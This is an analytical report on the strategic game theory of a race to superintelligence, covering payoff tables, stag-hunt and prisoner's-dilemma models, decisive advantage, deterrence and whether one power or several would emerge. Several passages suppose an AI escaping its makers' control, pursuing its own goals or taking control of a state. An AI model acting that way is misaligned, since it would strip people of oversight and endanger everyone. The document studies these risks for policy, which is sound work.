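# Strategic interaction during an abrupt transition to superintelligence, and whether it has a stable equilibrium

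## What would it mean for the transition to have no stable equilibrium?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive work. Several companies are trying to build it. Some researchers expect AI to go from roughly human-level to superintelligent in months or less, which is faster than institutions normally respond. During an abrupt transition, each laboratory and government would have to choose between speeding up, slowing down, bargaining and fighting, and the best choice for each would depend on what the others did. Game theory is the branch of mathematics that studies choices of this kind. People often use its vocabulary to claim that the race to superintelligence has no stable equilibrium, but they mean at least four different things by this.

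### The players and their options

*Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), by the historian Niall Ferguson, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the United States and China, and finds that only money and physical limits constrain them. The two races overlap, and a company and its government can want different things. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on all leading laboratories to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him and President Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The common practice of treating the United States as one player with one set of goals is therefore a simplification.

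Other states matter too, because some could steal a finished model and some host the factories that make the chips. An AI system is a tool while its makers control it, but it becomes a player if it escapes their control and pursues goals of its own. A simpler way to model that danger is to replace the AI's moves with a single number, the catastrophe probability q, which is the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it and everyone is ruined.

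A player can race (develop at full speed), pause (halt) or pace itself (advance no faster than safety work allows). It can also offer a deal, sabotage a rival's data centres, or attack now because it expects to be weaker later. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause development, as The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports.

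The largest gain would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to give its holder lasting dominance over all rivals. Researchers disagree about whether superintelligence would provide one. The worst outcomes are domination by a rival with that advantage and the loss of control that q measures. Pausing also has a downside, because it would delay any benefits of the technology.

All this would happen under extreme time pressure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines the past century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. The players may also not know when the critical period has begun. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House and RAND, 2025) includes debate over whether the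 greatest risks come from the race itself or from the ambiguous period before human-level AI arrives.

### Best replies and equilibrium

A strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation it might face. A payoff is a number that ranks an outcome for one player, with higher numbers for better outcomes. In the table below, laboratories A and B each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to hold back or race. A's payoff comes first in each cell. The numbers are invented and already include the risk of catastrophe.

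| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best reply is the choice that gives A the most, given what B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and 3 by racing, so its best reply is to hold back. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing, so its best reply is to race. The same goes for B. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. This game has two in which neither side chooses at random: both hold back, or both race. For an equilibrium to be stable, the players must also be able to reach it, and it must survive small errors, doubts and shocks.

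Two refinements of Nash equilibrium matter for races that unfold over time. One is subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires each player's plan to be a best reply from every point in the game onward, including points that the players never expect to reach. This rules out threats that a player would not want to carry out. Suppose a government threatens to bomb a rival's data centres if the rival starts to train a superintelligence. Bombing would start a war that leaves the government 10 worse off, and letting the training go ahead would leave it 5 worse off. There is a Nash equilibrium in which the rival believes the threat and holds back, so the government never has to act on it. This equilibrium is not subgame-perfect, because if the rival trained anyway, the government would rather lose 5 than 10 and would do nothing. If the government instead expected to lose 50 from the rival's superintelligence,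 the threat would be credible, because bombing would be the smaller loss.

A Markov-perfect equilibrium also requires that choices depend only on the current state of the game. In an AI race, the state might include each side's progress, its stock of chips and whether inspectors are in place. A laboratory with a six-month lead then behaves the same way whether it earned the lead or stole it. This restriction makes long races much easier to solve, but it also rules out plans such as "we hold back for as long as you have never cheated", unless the cheating changed the state. So when a model of this type predicts that cooperation fails, the reason may be that its players can't respond to past behaviour.

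### Four claims in one phrase

Taken literally, the phrase means that no equilibrium exists, so whatever the players do, at least one of them would want to change. John Nash proved in 1950 that a game with finitely many players and options always has an equilibrium if players may randomise. There can be none when the options form a continuum, as when each side picks an exact moment to strike and wants to strike just before the other. Most people probably don't mean the phrase in this literal sense.

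There may instead be several equilibria and nothing that selects one. Both laboratories in the table prefer mutual restraint to a race, but A cannot tell from the payoffs alone which outcome B expects. Talk, precedent or a treaty could align their expectations. Without these, the laboratories may guess differently, and the one that holds back gets 0.

Mutual restraint can also be an equilibrium and still be fragile. If A believes that B will hold back with probability p, holding back gives A an average payoff of 4p and racing gives 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better only when p exceeds one half. If the payoff from racing alone rises from 3 to 3.9, mutual restraint remains an equilibrium, because 4 is still more than 3.9, but A now has to be about 91% sure that B will hold back. A rumour or a misread satellite picture could then start a race that neither side wanted.

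If the same payoff is raised to 5, racing is better for A whatever B does, and likewise for B, so both race and get 1 each when they could have had 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is stable but disastrous. A laboratory that stops for a month by accident does better by starting again, even if its rival reassures it. If q is high, both sides keep racing towards catastrophe.

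In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, mutual racing is disastrous but stable, because an equilibrium describes the players' conduct, and here that conduct hardly changes. People often mistake this outcome for a fragile peace, perhaps because everything around the players would be in upheaval, and the mistake matters for policy. Inspectors and hotlines can rescue a fragile agreement by removing doubt about the other side, but here each player would race even against a rival it trusted completely. Only a change in the payoffs helps, such as a penalty for racing or a guaranteed share of the benefits for those who hold back.

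### Aschenbrenner's version

The best-known statement of the claim is in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he wrote that any "arms control equilibrium" between closely matched rivals seems "extremely unstable", at least in the first period around the arrival of superintelligence, because "breakout" is too easy. A country that secretly broke the agreement could complete the last stage of AI development and dominate the others before they caught up.

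Aschenbrenner names both the incentive to race ahead and the fear that others will act on it, but these pressures belong to different games. Fear of the other side breaks an agreement that both would like to keep, as in the version of the table with 3.9. If the incentive is strong enough to make a player defect against a rival it trusts, restraint was never an equilibrium, and the racing that follows is stable. He does not say which pressure would make restraint fail, and his wording fits either.

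In a footnote, Aschenbrenner judges the stability of arms control by whether one country could overwhelm the others with a crash programme to build more weapons. Arms control in the 1980s passed this test because it left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each. A world with no nuclear weapons would fail it, since the first country to build a few could dominate the rest. He thinks AI resembles the disarmed world because he assumes that a lead of months would be decisive. The test is a good one, but its result depends on how large a lead dominance requires and how quickly rivals can respond. If dominance takes a year's lead, and rivals would notice a crash programme and match it within weeks, then cheating gains little. If a few weeks' lead is enough, a country that cheats could become dominant before its rivals catch up.

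He rules out a stable agreement between near-equals during a fast transition, but not every stable arrangement. He wants a coalition of democracies to get about two years ahead of China and then offer it non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for rules against proliferation. He thinks China would accept because it would know that it could no longer win.

### How abrupt would it be?

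The usual reason to expect an abrupt transition is feedback. AI systems help with AI research, the research yields better systems, and these help more. Feedback does not guarantee a runaway, because new ideas also become harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out which force wins. They define self-sustaining acceleration as progress that keeps speeding up even if nobody adds researchers or computing power. In a simplified form of their model it occurs when

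r × s × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. s is the proportion by which research effort rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI ability. c is the number of points AI gains when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The economists set r at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year, and c at 6.5. The loop then sustains itself if s exceeds 1/6.5, or about 15%.

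To estimate s, the economists took a fourfold productivity gain reported by Anthropic's staff and spread it over the 16 points that Anthropic's models had gained since February 2025. That gives about 9% a point, which makes the whole product a little under 0.6. They think the fourfold figure is too high, but also that s has been rising, so an average over the period may understate its present value. The futurist Ramez Naam was more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculated in the same month, September 2026, that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. On the economists' numbers, it would need to be less than twice as strong. Both estimates put the loop below the threshold, but the gap between them shows how poor the data are.

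Better data arrived in November from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal records. It found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of the company's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR attaches heavy caveats. It thinks the true speed-up could be anywhere between 1.3 and 3. The benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to check, and the years used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

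This is good evidence of feedback but much weaker evidence of a runaway. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. Improvements that spread between organisations can also make the whole field self-amplifying in this model, even when no single organisation is. Publication and theft, which are strategic choices, could therefore help cause the abrupt transition.

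Other evidence is less dramatic. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's research staff logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, but that agents rarely did high-level planning. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update estimated that agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks alone, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Yet OpenAI's own version of the capabilities index had risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, barely faster than the 14 points a year that the research group Epoch AI measures for the period since late 2024. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives both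 figures.

Agents also do much worse when success can't be checked automatically. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kirgis, Schwartz, Rabanser and colleagues gave agents six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer the research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. Only two cases were tested, and the reviewers knew the work was machine-written. Still, the agents showed poor judgement, dropping promising directions early and answering criticism by adding caveats. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) likewise found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

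Doubling the speed of progress would fit ten years of it into five. Fitting it into months would take a speed-up of more than ten times, and nobody knows how long it would take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence at today's pace. An abrupt transition is a serious possibility, more so since METR's report, but no measurement shows that one is under way. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that finding. Cunningham and colleagues list several possible obstacles, including shortages of computing power and data, and political resistance.

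Rivals would find it hard to tell if this changed. Infobae reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful, on the grounds that it might help competitors go faster. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that, apart from one jump, the rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration becomes clear only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

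## Would the first to reach superintelligence win everything?

Aschenbrenner's case against arms control and many other arguments for instability depend on the premise that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

### How a lead in time could become lasting control

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this view the "dominance doctrine" and piece it together from the writings of its supporters. In this view, one project starts with a small lead in time and is the first to hand most of its research over to AI. Its lead then grows as better AI speeds up the research. The project turns its lead in capability into military and economic advantages, such as cyberattacks that disable a rival's forces, much better missile defences and factories that run themselves. With these it could neutralise its rivals with little harm to itself. Finally,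 it would shut down every other advanced AI programme, by threat or by force, so that nobody could challenge it again.

Parts of this view are common among people who build AI. Amadori and colleagues quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. They also quote Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors, who compare the only country with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The doctrine assumes that the winner keeps control of its own AI, since no country wins if that control is lost.

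### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose one side is three months ahead and capability doubles at regular intervals. The ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's is then 2 raised to the number of doublings in those three months. The last column shows what the ratio would be if the follower cut the gap to two weeks, perhaps by stealing a model.

| Capability doubles every | Ratio with a three-month lead | Ratio with a two-week lead |
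|---|---|---|
| year | 1.19 | 1.03 |
| month | 8 | 1.4 |
| week | about 8,000 (13 doublings) | 4 |

As long as growth stays exponential and the lead stays at three months, these ratios do not change. With monthly doubling, the leader is 8 times ahead in January and still 8 times ahead in June, although both sides have become 32 times as capable.

If the growth rate keeps rising, the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's increases, even if the lead in time stays the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes a toy model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, in which AI researchers run on the computers they improve. Computing speed doubles after two years, again after one more year, again after six more months, and so on, until it becomes infinite at four years. On a smooth version of this path, a leader who is three months ahead is 1.25 times as capable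 as its rival a year before reaching the four-year point, 4 times a month before and 14 times a week before.

Nobody expects infinite capability, and Ord thinks that even growth heading towards it is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply. He proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time, the length of one round of self-improvement, shrinks towards zero fast enough. That is unlikely, because training a model or making a new chip takes time. But the ratio of the leader's capability to its rival's can grow even when the generation time never changes. If each round takes three months and adds the square of the current capability, then capability that starts at 1 rises to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. A leader one round ahead is at first twice as capable as its rival, then 3, 7 and 43 times as capable.

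It is hard to translate these ratios into power. Ord points out that there is no agreed measure of intelligence, and several models track the computing efficiency of AI instead. An eightfold lead in efficiency would let the leader run eight times as many AI researchers on the same chips, which is a big advantage but far from enough to conquer anyone. Algorithmic efficiency has recently been roughly tripling each year, and at that pace a three-month lead would make the leader's AI about 1.3 times as efficient as its rival's.

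### The case against racing

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that at least matches the most competent humans in every kind of cognitive work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing to build it is in no country's interest. They find four premises behind the opposite view:

1. AGI is feasible soon.
2. Whoever controls AGI while competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
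3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
4. Some rival is racing, or probably will.

They dispute that a rival is bound to race, though they do not contest that AGI may come soon or that a rival's dominance would be a grave threat. In July 2025, they saw little government investment in frontier AI, staff moving between leading laboratories and countries, and developers publishing many of their best models for anyone to download. They worried that if one country raced, it would drive its rival to race too. More than a year later, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, still judged that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. This is weak evidence about what China would do if it saw an American project suddenly pulling away.

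Even if all four premises are true, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing is unwise. AI that does what its makers intend could still cause a catastrophe, because the winner could misuse it or people could gradually hand over power to it. Racing also leaves less time for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with the systems at each level of capability.

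Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that reaching superintelligence first would give a decisive advantage, because dominance may depend on how far ahead the leader is. A country with level-30 AI might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Supporters of racing seem to imagine a level of capability at which AI beats all weaker AI, including AI from one level below. If dominance depends on the size of the lead, the leader would have to get far ahead and stay there long enough to use its advantage.

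### Can the leader stay ahead?

Theft is the quickest way to catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level would keep out a well-resourced state that made theft a top priority. Experts generally place AI companies at level two or three, and a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to get them to level four. A laboratory that waited for an abrupt transition to begin before tightening its security would probably be too late.

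Rivals can also catch up legally. They can train their own models on a better model's answers, a technique called distillation, and they save effort by using an approach that someone else has shown to work. The leader may even help them. Hoffman notes in *Paths to singleton* that renting out an AI may be the most profitable use of it, and rivals with money could then use the best AI available to build their own. But the leader could stop selling access and have its AI work only on self-improvement, which would end renting and distillation, though not theft.

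A rival that stole a perfect copy of the leader's model would still need as many chips to equal the leader. In the models that Ord reviews, the amount of AI labour is computing power multiplied by efficiency, so a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips would have a tenth as many AI researchers and would start to fall behind again.

Shortages of computing power could hold back the leader too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument that catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it, because extra chips and data bring diminishing returns. Supporters of the dominance doctrine reply that AI could design better chips and speed up their production. It probably could, but factories would still need time to make each new generation, so this feedback loop would be slow. Better algorithms don't require new factories, so if software improvements alone can sustain a fast feedback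 loop, the leader could pull far ahead within months. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible.

They also expect states that are falling behind to consider sabotage or attack, which could stop the leader before its advantage became decisive.

### Factories and nuclear weapons

A large lead in capability still has to be turned into military power. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, the political scientist James Fearon imagines an AI with a brilliant design for drone swarms. Someone would have to build the factories, set up production and fit the drones into an army, and each step involves thousands of decisions by people who disagree. Aschenbrenner's answer is an industrial explosion in which robots build the factories. That could happen eventually, but robotics has advanced more slowly than AI software, and the leader may have only months. Cyberweapons are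 the more plausible threat from a short lead because they need no factories.

Nuclear weapons are a harder obstacle because they let a state destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. Fearon points out that North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its arsenal makes it quite secure against invasion. However much its economy grew, a country with AGI could conquer a nuclear rival only with a first strike that destroyed all the rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defence.

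Fearon thinks both are unlikely. In a disarming strike, the attacker has to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads all at once, and nobody can rehearse this under real conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival has a dozen submarines at sea and the attacker has a 99% chance of sinking each one, independently of the others. There is still an 11% chance that at least one survives to retaliate. A frightened state could also get around missile defence by smuggling warheads into the enemy's country or hiding them on the seabed. A cyberattack might disable the rival's command system, but probably only temporarily, so the attacker would then have to attack physically or overthrow the government.

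AI would help both the side hiding its weapons and the side hunting for them. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point suggests that underwater drones could imitate the signature of a missile submarine and AI could insert fake images into satellite feeds. It concludes that decisive leads in this contest may be short and hard to measure while they last.

Those who expect a decisive advantage think arguments like Fearon's underestimate superintelligence. Aschenbrenner claims the military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents, because better sensors would expose submarines and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every missile. Rendall and colleagues suggest that humans who ask whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. They also object that a threat can be probable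 even if it is hard to imagine.

The gorilla comparison is a good reason to be unsure what superintelligence could eventually do, but a weaker reason to think that the leading country could do it within a few months and be confident enough of success to risk its own cities. Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders.

A country can also lose without being conquered. According to *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from the AI policy think tank IAPS, China would be "near-totally disempowered" if the Communist Party lost power or if China ceased to be a great power. Nuclear weapons do little to keep a country from being eclipsed economically, and they do not protect its government from subversion. They also do not protect one AI company from another, so the first company to reach superintelligence might crush its commercial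 rivals even if its country could not dominate a nuclear power.

### One dominant power or several?

The transition could end with a single power in control, which writers on the subject call a singleton or a unipolar outcome, or with several powers that each keep some control, a multipolar outcome. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have a simple model of which to expect. Their players are power-seeking AIs, though the same logic applies to states. The leader attacks as soon as it can and the follower builds a defence as soon as it can. A single power results if

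attack time < lag + defence time

Here the lag is how far the follower is behind the leader. If the lag is 90 days, the defence takes 30 days and the attack takes 60, the leader wins because its attack finishes 60 days before the follower's defence is ready. If theft cuts the lag to 10 days, the follower's defence is ready after 40 days, before the attack finishes, and both survive. The time needed to reach dangerous capability doesn't affect the outcome, because the model assumes it is the same for both sides. An abrupt transition favours the leader in this model only if it shortens attacks or lengthens defences.

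In one example, the lag is probably months while attacks and defences take days, and the chance that a single power emerges is at least 92%. That figure follows almost entirely from the assumption that attacks are quick. The basic model also allows only one round of action, excludes bargaining and lets any attack succeed if the defence is not ready. A nuclear arsenal that can survive a first strike is like a defence that was ready before the race began, at least against attacks that the threat of retaliation deters. Among nuclear states, it therefore seems likelier that several powers would survive than the 92% figure implies.

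A single power would probably last longer than a balance among several. Hoffman argues that it would have the motive and the means to suppress every challenger, so several powers can become one but not the reverse. Conquest might also become more profitable. Humans often gain more by trading with their neighbours than by conquering them, because much of a conquered country's value lies in the skills of its people, whereas an AI could copy itself onto the computers it seized. If several powers had a 1% chance each year of collapsing into one, they would have an even chance of doing so within 69 years. But that yearly chance need not stay constant. Hoffman notes that powers might punish aggressors together, or make their own hardware useless to a conqueror.

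Dominance by one country would be an equilibrium, since no other player could gain by resisting, and it would survive most shocks. If the race ends this way, the instability is limited to the period before somebody wins. But Amadori and colleagues doubt that the winning state could be sure of its internal stability. A small group that controls the state's AI might seize power, or the AI might take control for itself. In the second case, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the dominant power would not be a country.

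Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively think that several powers would be safer for humanity than one. If each superintelligent AI has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single dominant AI would probably not share them, but about a tenth of a large number of AIs would. This assumes that the AIs fail independently. If developers all use similar training methods, their AIs could all have the same flaw. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that constant war between the AIs could make the multipolar outcome worse.

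### What a smaller prize would change

Making victory less valuable can weaken the incentive to race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) treats the winner's advantage as a parameter from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all). Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show the effect with payoff tables. In their table for the case in favor of racing, each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. They then lower the payoff from mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and the payoff from racing alone to 3 because they doubt it would bring dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

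This is correct only in the strict sense that mutual restraint is now a Nash equilibrium. With their final numbers, a side whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or holds back, while a side whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a side with even the slightest doubt that its rival will hold back does better by racing.

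The prize for racing alone has to shrink further before holding back can be the better choice for a side that is unsure of its rival. If racing alone is worth 2.5, a side does better to hold back when it is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. If racing alone is worth 2, it needs to be only more than half sure. According to the paper, only the order of its payoffs matters, so these thresholds are illustrations.

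The tables also leave out part of the effect. If victory does not bring dominance, defeat is less bad too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say this in a footnote but keep the loser's payoff at 0. Raising it to 0.5, with racing alone still worth 2.5, lowers the required confidence from two-thirds to one half. A country could therefore make restraint easier by protecting itself against defeat, for example with a more secure nuclear arsenal, even if it could not reduce what a winner would gain.

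In all these cases, the incentive to race depends on the prize that the players expect. A government that believes the winner will take everything has the same reason to race whether or not that belief is correct.

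## Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust?

The incentive to race also depends on the risk of losing control of the AI. A two-player game with two choices is enough to show how large that risk must be before a player prefers to hold back.

### A game with a 10% threshold

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, models the race as a game in which two players each decide once whether to race or pause, without seeing the other's decision. If both pause, nobody builds superintelligence and each gets 0. If only one races, that player builds it, and if both race, each has an even chance of building it first. Whoever builds it loses control of it with probability q, and both players then get −9. Otherwise, the builder gets 1 and the other player gets −1.

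Racing against a pauser therefore yields 1 with probability 1 − q and −9 with probability q, which averages 1 − 10q. If both race, winning and losing cancel out on average, leaving only the risk of catastrophe, so each gets −9q. Pausing against a racer yields −1 or −9 with the same probabilities, which averages −1 − 8q.

| Own choice and rival's choice | Average payoff | If q is 5% | If q is 20% |
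|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Race against a pauser | 1 − 10q | 0.5 | −1 |
| Both race | −9q | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| Pause against a racer | −1 − 8q | −1.4 | −2.6 |

If q is 5%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. If q is 20%, racing is still the best reply to racing, but a player whose rival pauses gets 0 by pausing and −1 by racing. This makes the game a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are then both equilibria. The change happens at 10%, where the payoff from racing against a rival who pauses, 1 − 10q, equals 0.

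More generally, let W be the value of winning and |D| the size of the loss from catastrophe. Racing alone is worth (1 − q)W − q|D|, so it beats a mutual pause only if

q < W / (W + |D|)

If catastrophe were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1%. The post quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who thinks deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this game, that is true only for players who value victory more than they fear catastrophe.

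The penalty for losing isn't in the formula because a player doesn't lose if it races alone or if both pause. Fear of defeat therefore can't turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does make pausing riskier. If q is 20%, a player should pause when it is more than 44% sure that its rival will. If the penalty for losing were 5 instead of 1, it would have to be about 71% sure.

The post assumes that the first superintelligence determines the outcome and that no later one can challenge it. It also assumes that a race between two players is no more dangerous than one player racing alone. But competition probably makes both players less careful. If it raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to more than about 29%, each player would do better to pause even if the other raced, and a mutual pause would be the only equilibrium.

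### Slowing down instead of stopping

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, model two countries that never stop. One of them is certain to develop AGI, and each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c when AGI arrives, which stands for accidents, misuse and war. A country at the baseline pace has a chance x, below one half, of beating a rival that accelerates. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

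c > (0.5 − x) × (value of coming first − value of coming second)

The right-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting c. If coming first is worth 10, coming second is worth 2 and x is 0.3, the gain is 1.6. If c is 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 2, it is what Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, with the same two equilibria as the stag hunt.

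In this model, how bad it is to lose does affect the threshold. Even if both countries keep to the baseline pace, one of them will come second, so each is tempted to improve its odds. An agreement to halt would remove that temptation. Making second place less bad therefore lowers the threshold for an agreement to slow down, but not for an agreement to halt.

Abraham and colleagues also let the game run over many rounds, in which the countries earn returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. If each country keeps to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

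h / (1 − h) × G < R

Here h is the chance that AGI arrives in any given round, and G is the gain from accelerating alone minus the cost c. R is how much more a country earns per round when both go slowly than when it accelerates alone. When c is 1, G is 0.6, and restraint requires an R of at least about 0.07 if h is 10%, but 5.4 if h is 90%. When c is 2, G is −0.4, and with h at 90%, restraint survives even if accelerating alone earns up to 3.6 more per round. When AGI is close, the final prize and danger outweigh everything earned on the way, which makes restraint harder in a prisoner's dilemma (c at 1) and easier in a stag hunt (c at 2).

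R is probably negative in practice, because a developer that releases better products sooner usually earns more. Restraint may still be possible if countries can respond to each other's past conduct. Abraham and colleagues consider a "grim trigger", in which both countries go slowly until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. Suppose c is 1 and each country earns 1 per round if both go slowly, 0.8 if both accelerate and 1.5 if it accelerates alone. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, keeping the agreement is worth 15 in total and breaking it about 13. If the chance is 90%, keeping it is worth 6.1 and breaking it 6.6, because the game will probably end before the punishment begins. The threat also works only if each country can detect the other's acceleration.

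### Why a leader might pause while its rival races

The players in these models are equally strong, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* adds a capability gap between a frontrunner and a laggard. Its other variables are the winner's advantage W, the harm C from losing control, and technological uncertainty σ, which makes the result of the race less predictable. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe winner is worth 1 − W, and catastrophe is worth −C. Pausing carries no risk of losing control. Racing makes a player more likely to win, but a player that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control.

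A state's choice depends on r, its rival's chance of winning if both choose the same strategy. If the rival pauses, the state should pause too when

C > (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × r − 1

If the rival races, the state should still pause when

C > (0.85W / 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × r − 1

The thresholds are low for the frontrunner, whose rival is unlikely to win, and high for the laggard. With W at 1, so that the loser gets nothing, and σ at 0.1, the formulas give these values:

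| State | Pauses if its rival pauses, when C exceeds | Pauses even if its rival races, when C exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning | 0 | 1.35 |
| Laggard with a 12% chance of winning | 3.56 | 16.4 |
| Either of two equals | 1.59 | 8.86 |

The paper distinguishes four "worlds" by their equilibria. In Preemption, both states race. Trust has two equilibria, one in which both states race and one in which both pause, as in a stag hunt. In Safe Harmony, both pause, and in Subversion, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. Two evenly matched states are in Preemption if C is 1, in Trust if C is 4 and in Safe Harmony if C is 9. The payoffs in the LessWrong post correspond to a C of 4, so in both models evenly matched states facing a 15% risk would be in a stag hunt.

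Subversion appears when the states are unequal. If C is 3, the frontrunner in the table should pause whatever the laggard does. If the laggard races, racing too would raise the frontrunner's chance of winning from 62% to 88%, but its victory would then carry a 15% risk of catastrophe. The laggard has only a 12% chance of winning if both pause, and racing raises that to 38%. It has much less to lose by racing, because it would probably be beaten if it paused.

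A modest lead can be more dangerous than equality. On the paper's formulas, the worst case is a frontrunner with about a 79% chance of winning, although the paper associates Preemption with near-parity. Mutual racing is then the only equilibrium until C reaches about 3.1, compared with 1.59 for exact equals, because the laggard is desperate enough to race and the frontrunner isn't secure enough to let it race unopposed. A smaller winner's advantage or more uncertainty would help. For equals, doubling σ lowers the first threshold from 1.59 to 0.76 and the second from 8.86 to 2.16.

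In the paper's model, somebody still wins when both states pause, so the pause is closer to what this report calls pacing than to the moratorium the paper says its result supports. A frontrunner can be careful because it can still reach superintelligence first. It would have much more to fear from a complete halt that the laggard ignored.

The 15% figure is also rough. It rests on surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to disasters on this scale. Median estimates for human extinction are lower, at around 5%. The surveys cover advanced AI in general, so they don't measure how much of the danger comes from racing or how much a pause would remove.

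### The argument for a trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the race is a trust dilemma (also called a stag hunt). They grant two premises of the case for racing: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that these premises also make racing extremely dangerous. They do not estimate the chance of losing control.

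An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it. It would give that state a decisive advantage only if its capabilities rose very quickly, which is when it would be hardest to control. Building it could also provoke an attack by rivals, or let the few people in control of it overthrow their own country's democracy. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state would not build superintelligence if it believed its rival would not build it either.

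They think a non-negligible chance of such disasters is enough for this conclusion. That is true if states want only security, because winning then gives them little that a mutual pause would not, so W and the threshold W / (W + |D|) are both close to 0. A state that also wants dominance has a higher W, and it might race even against a rival it trusted completely.

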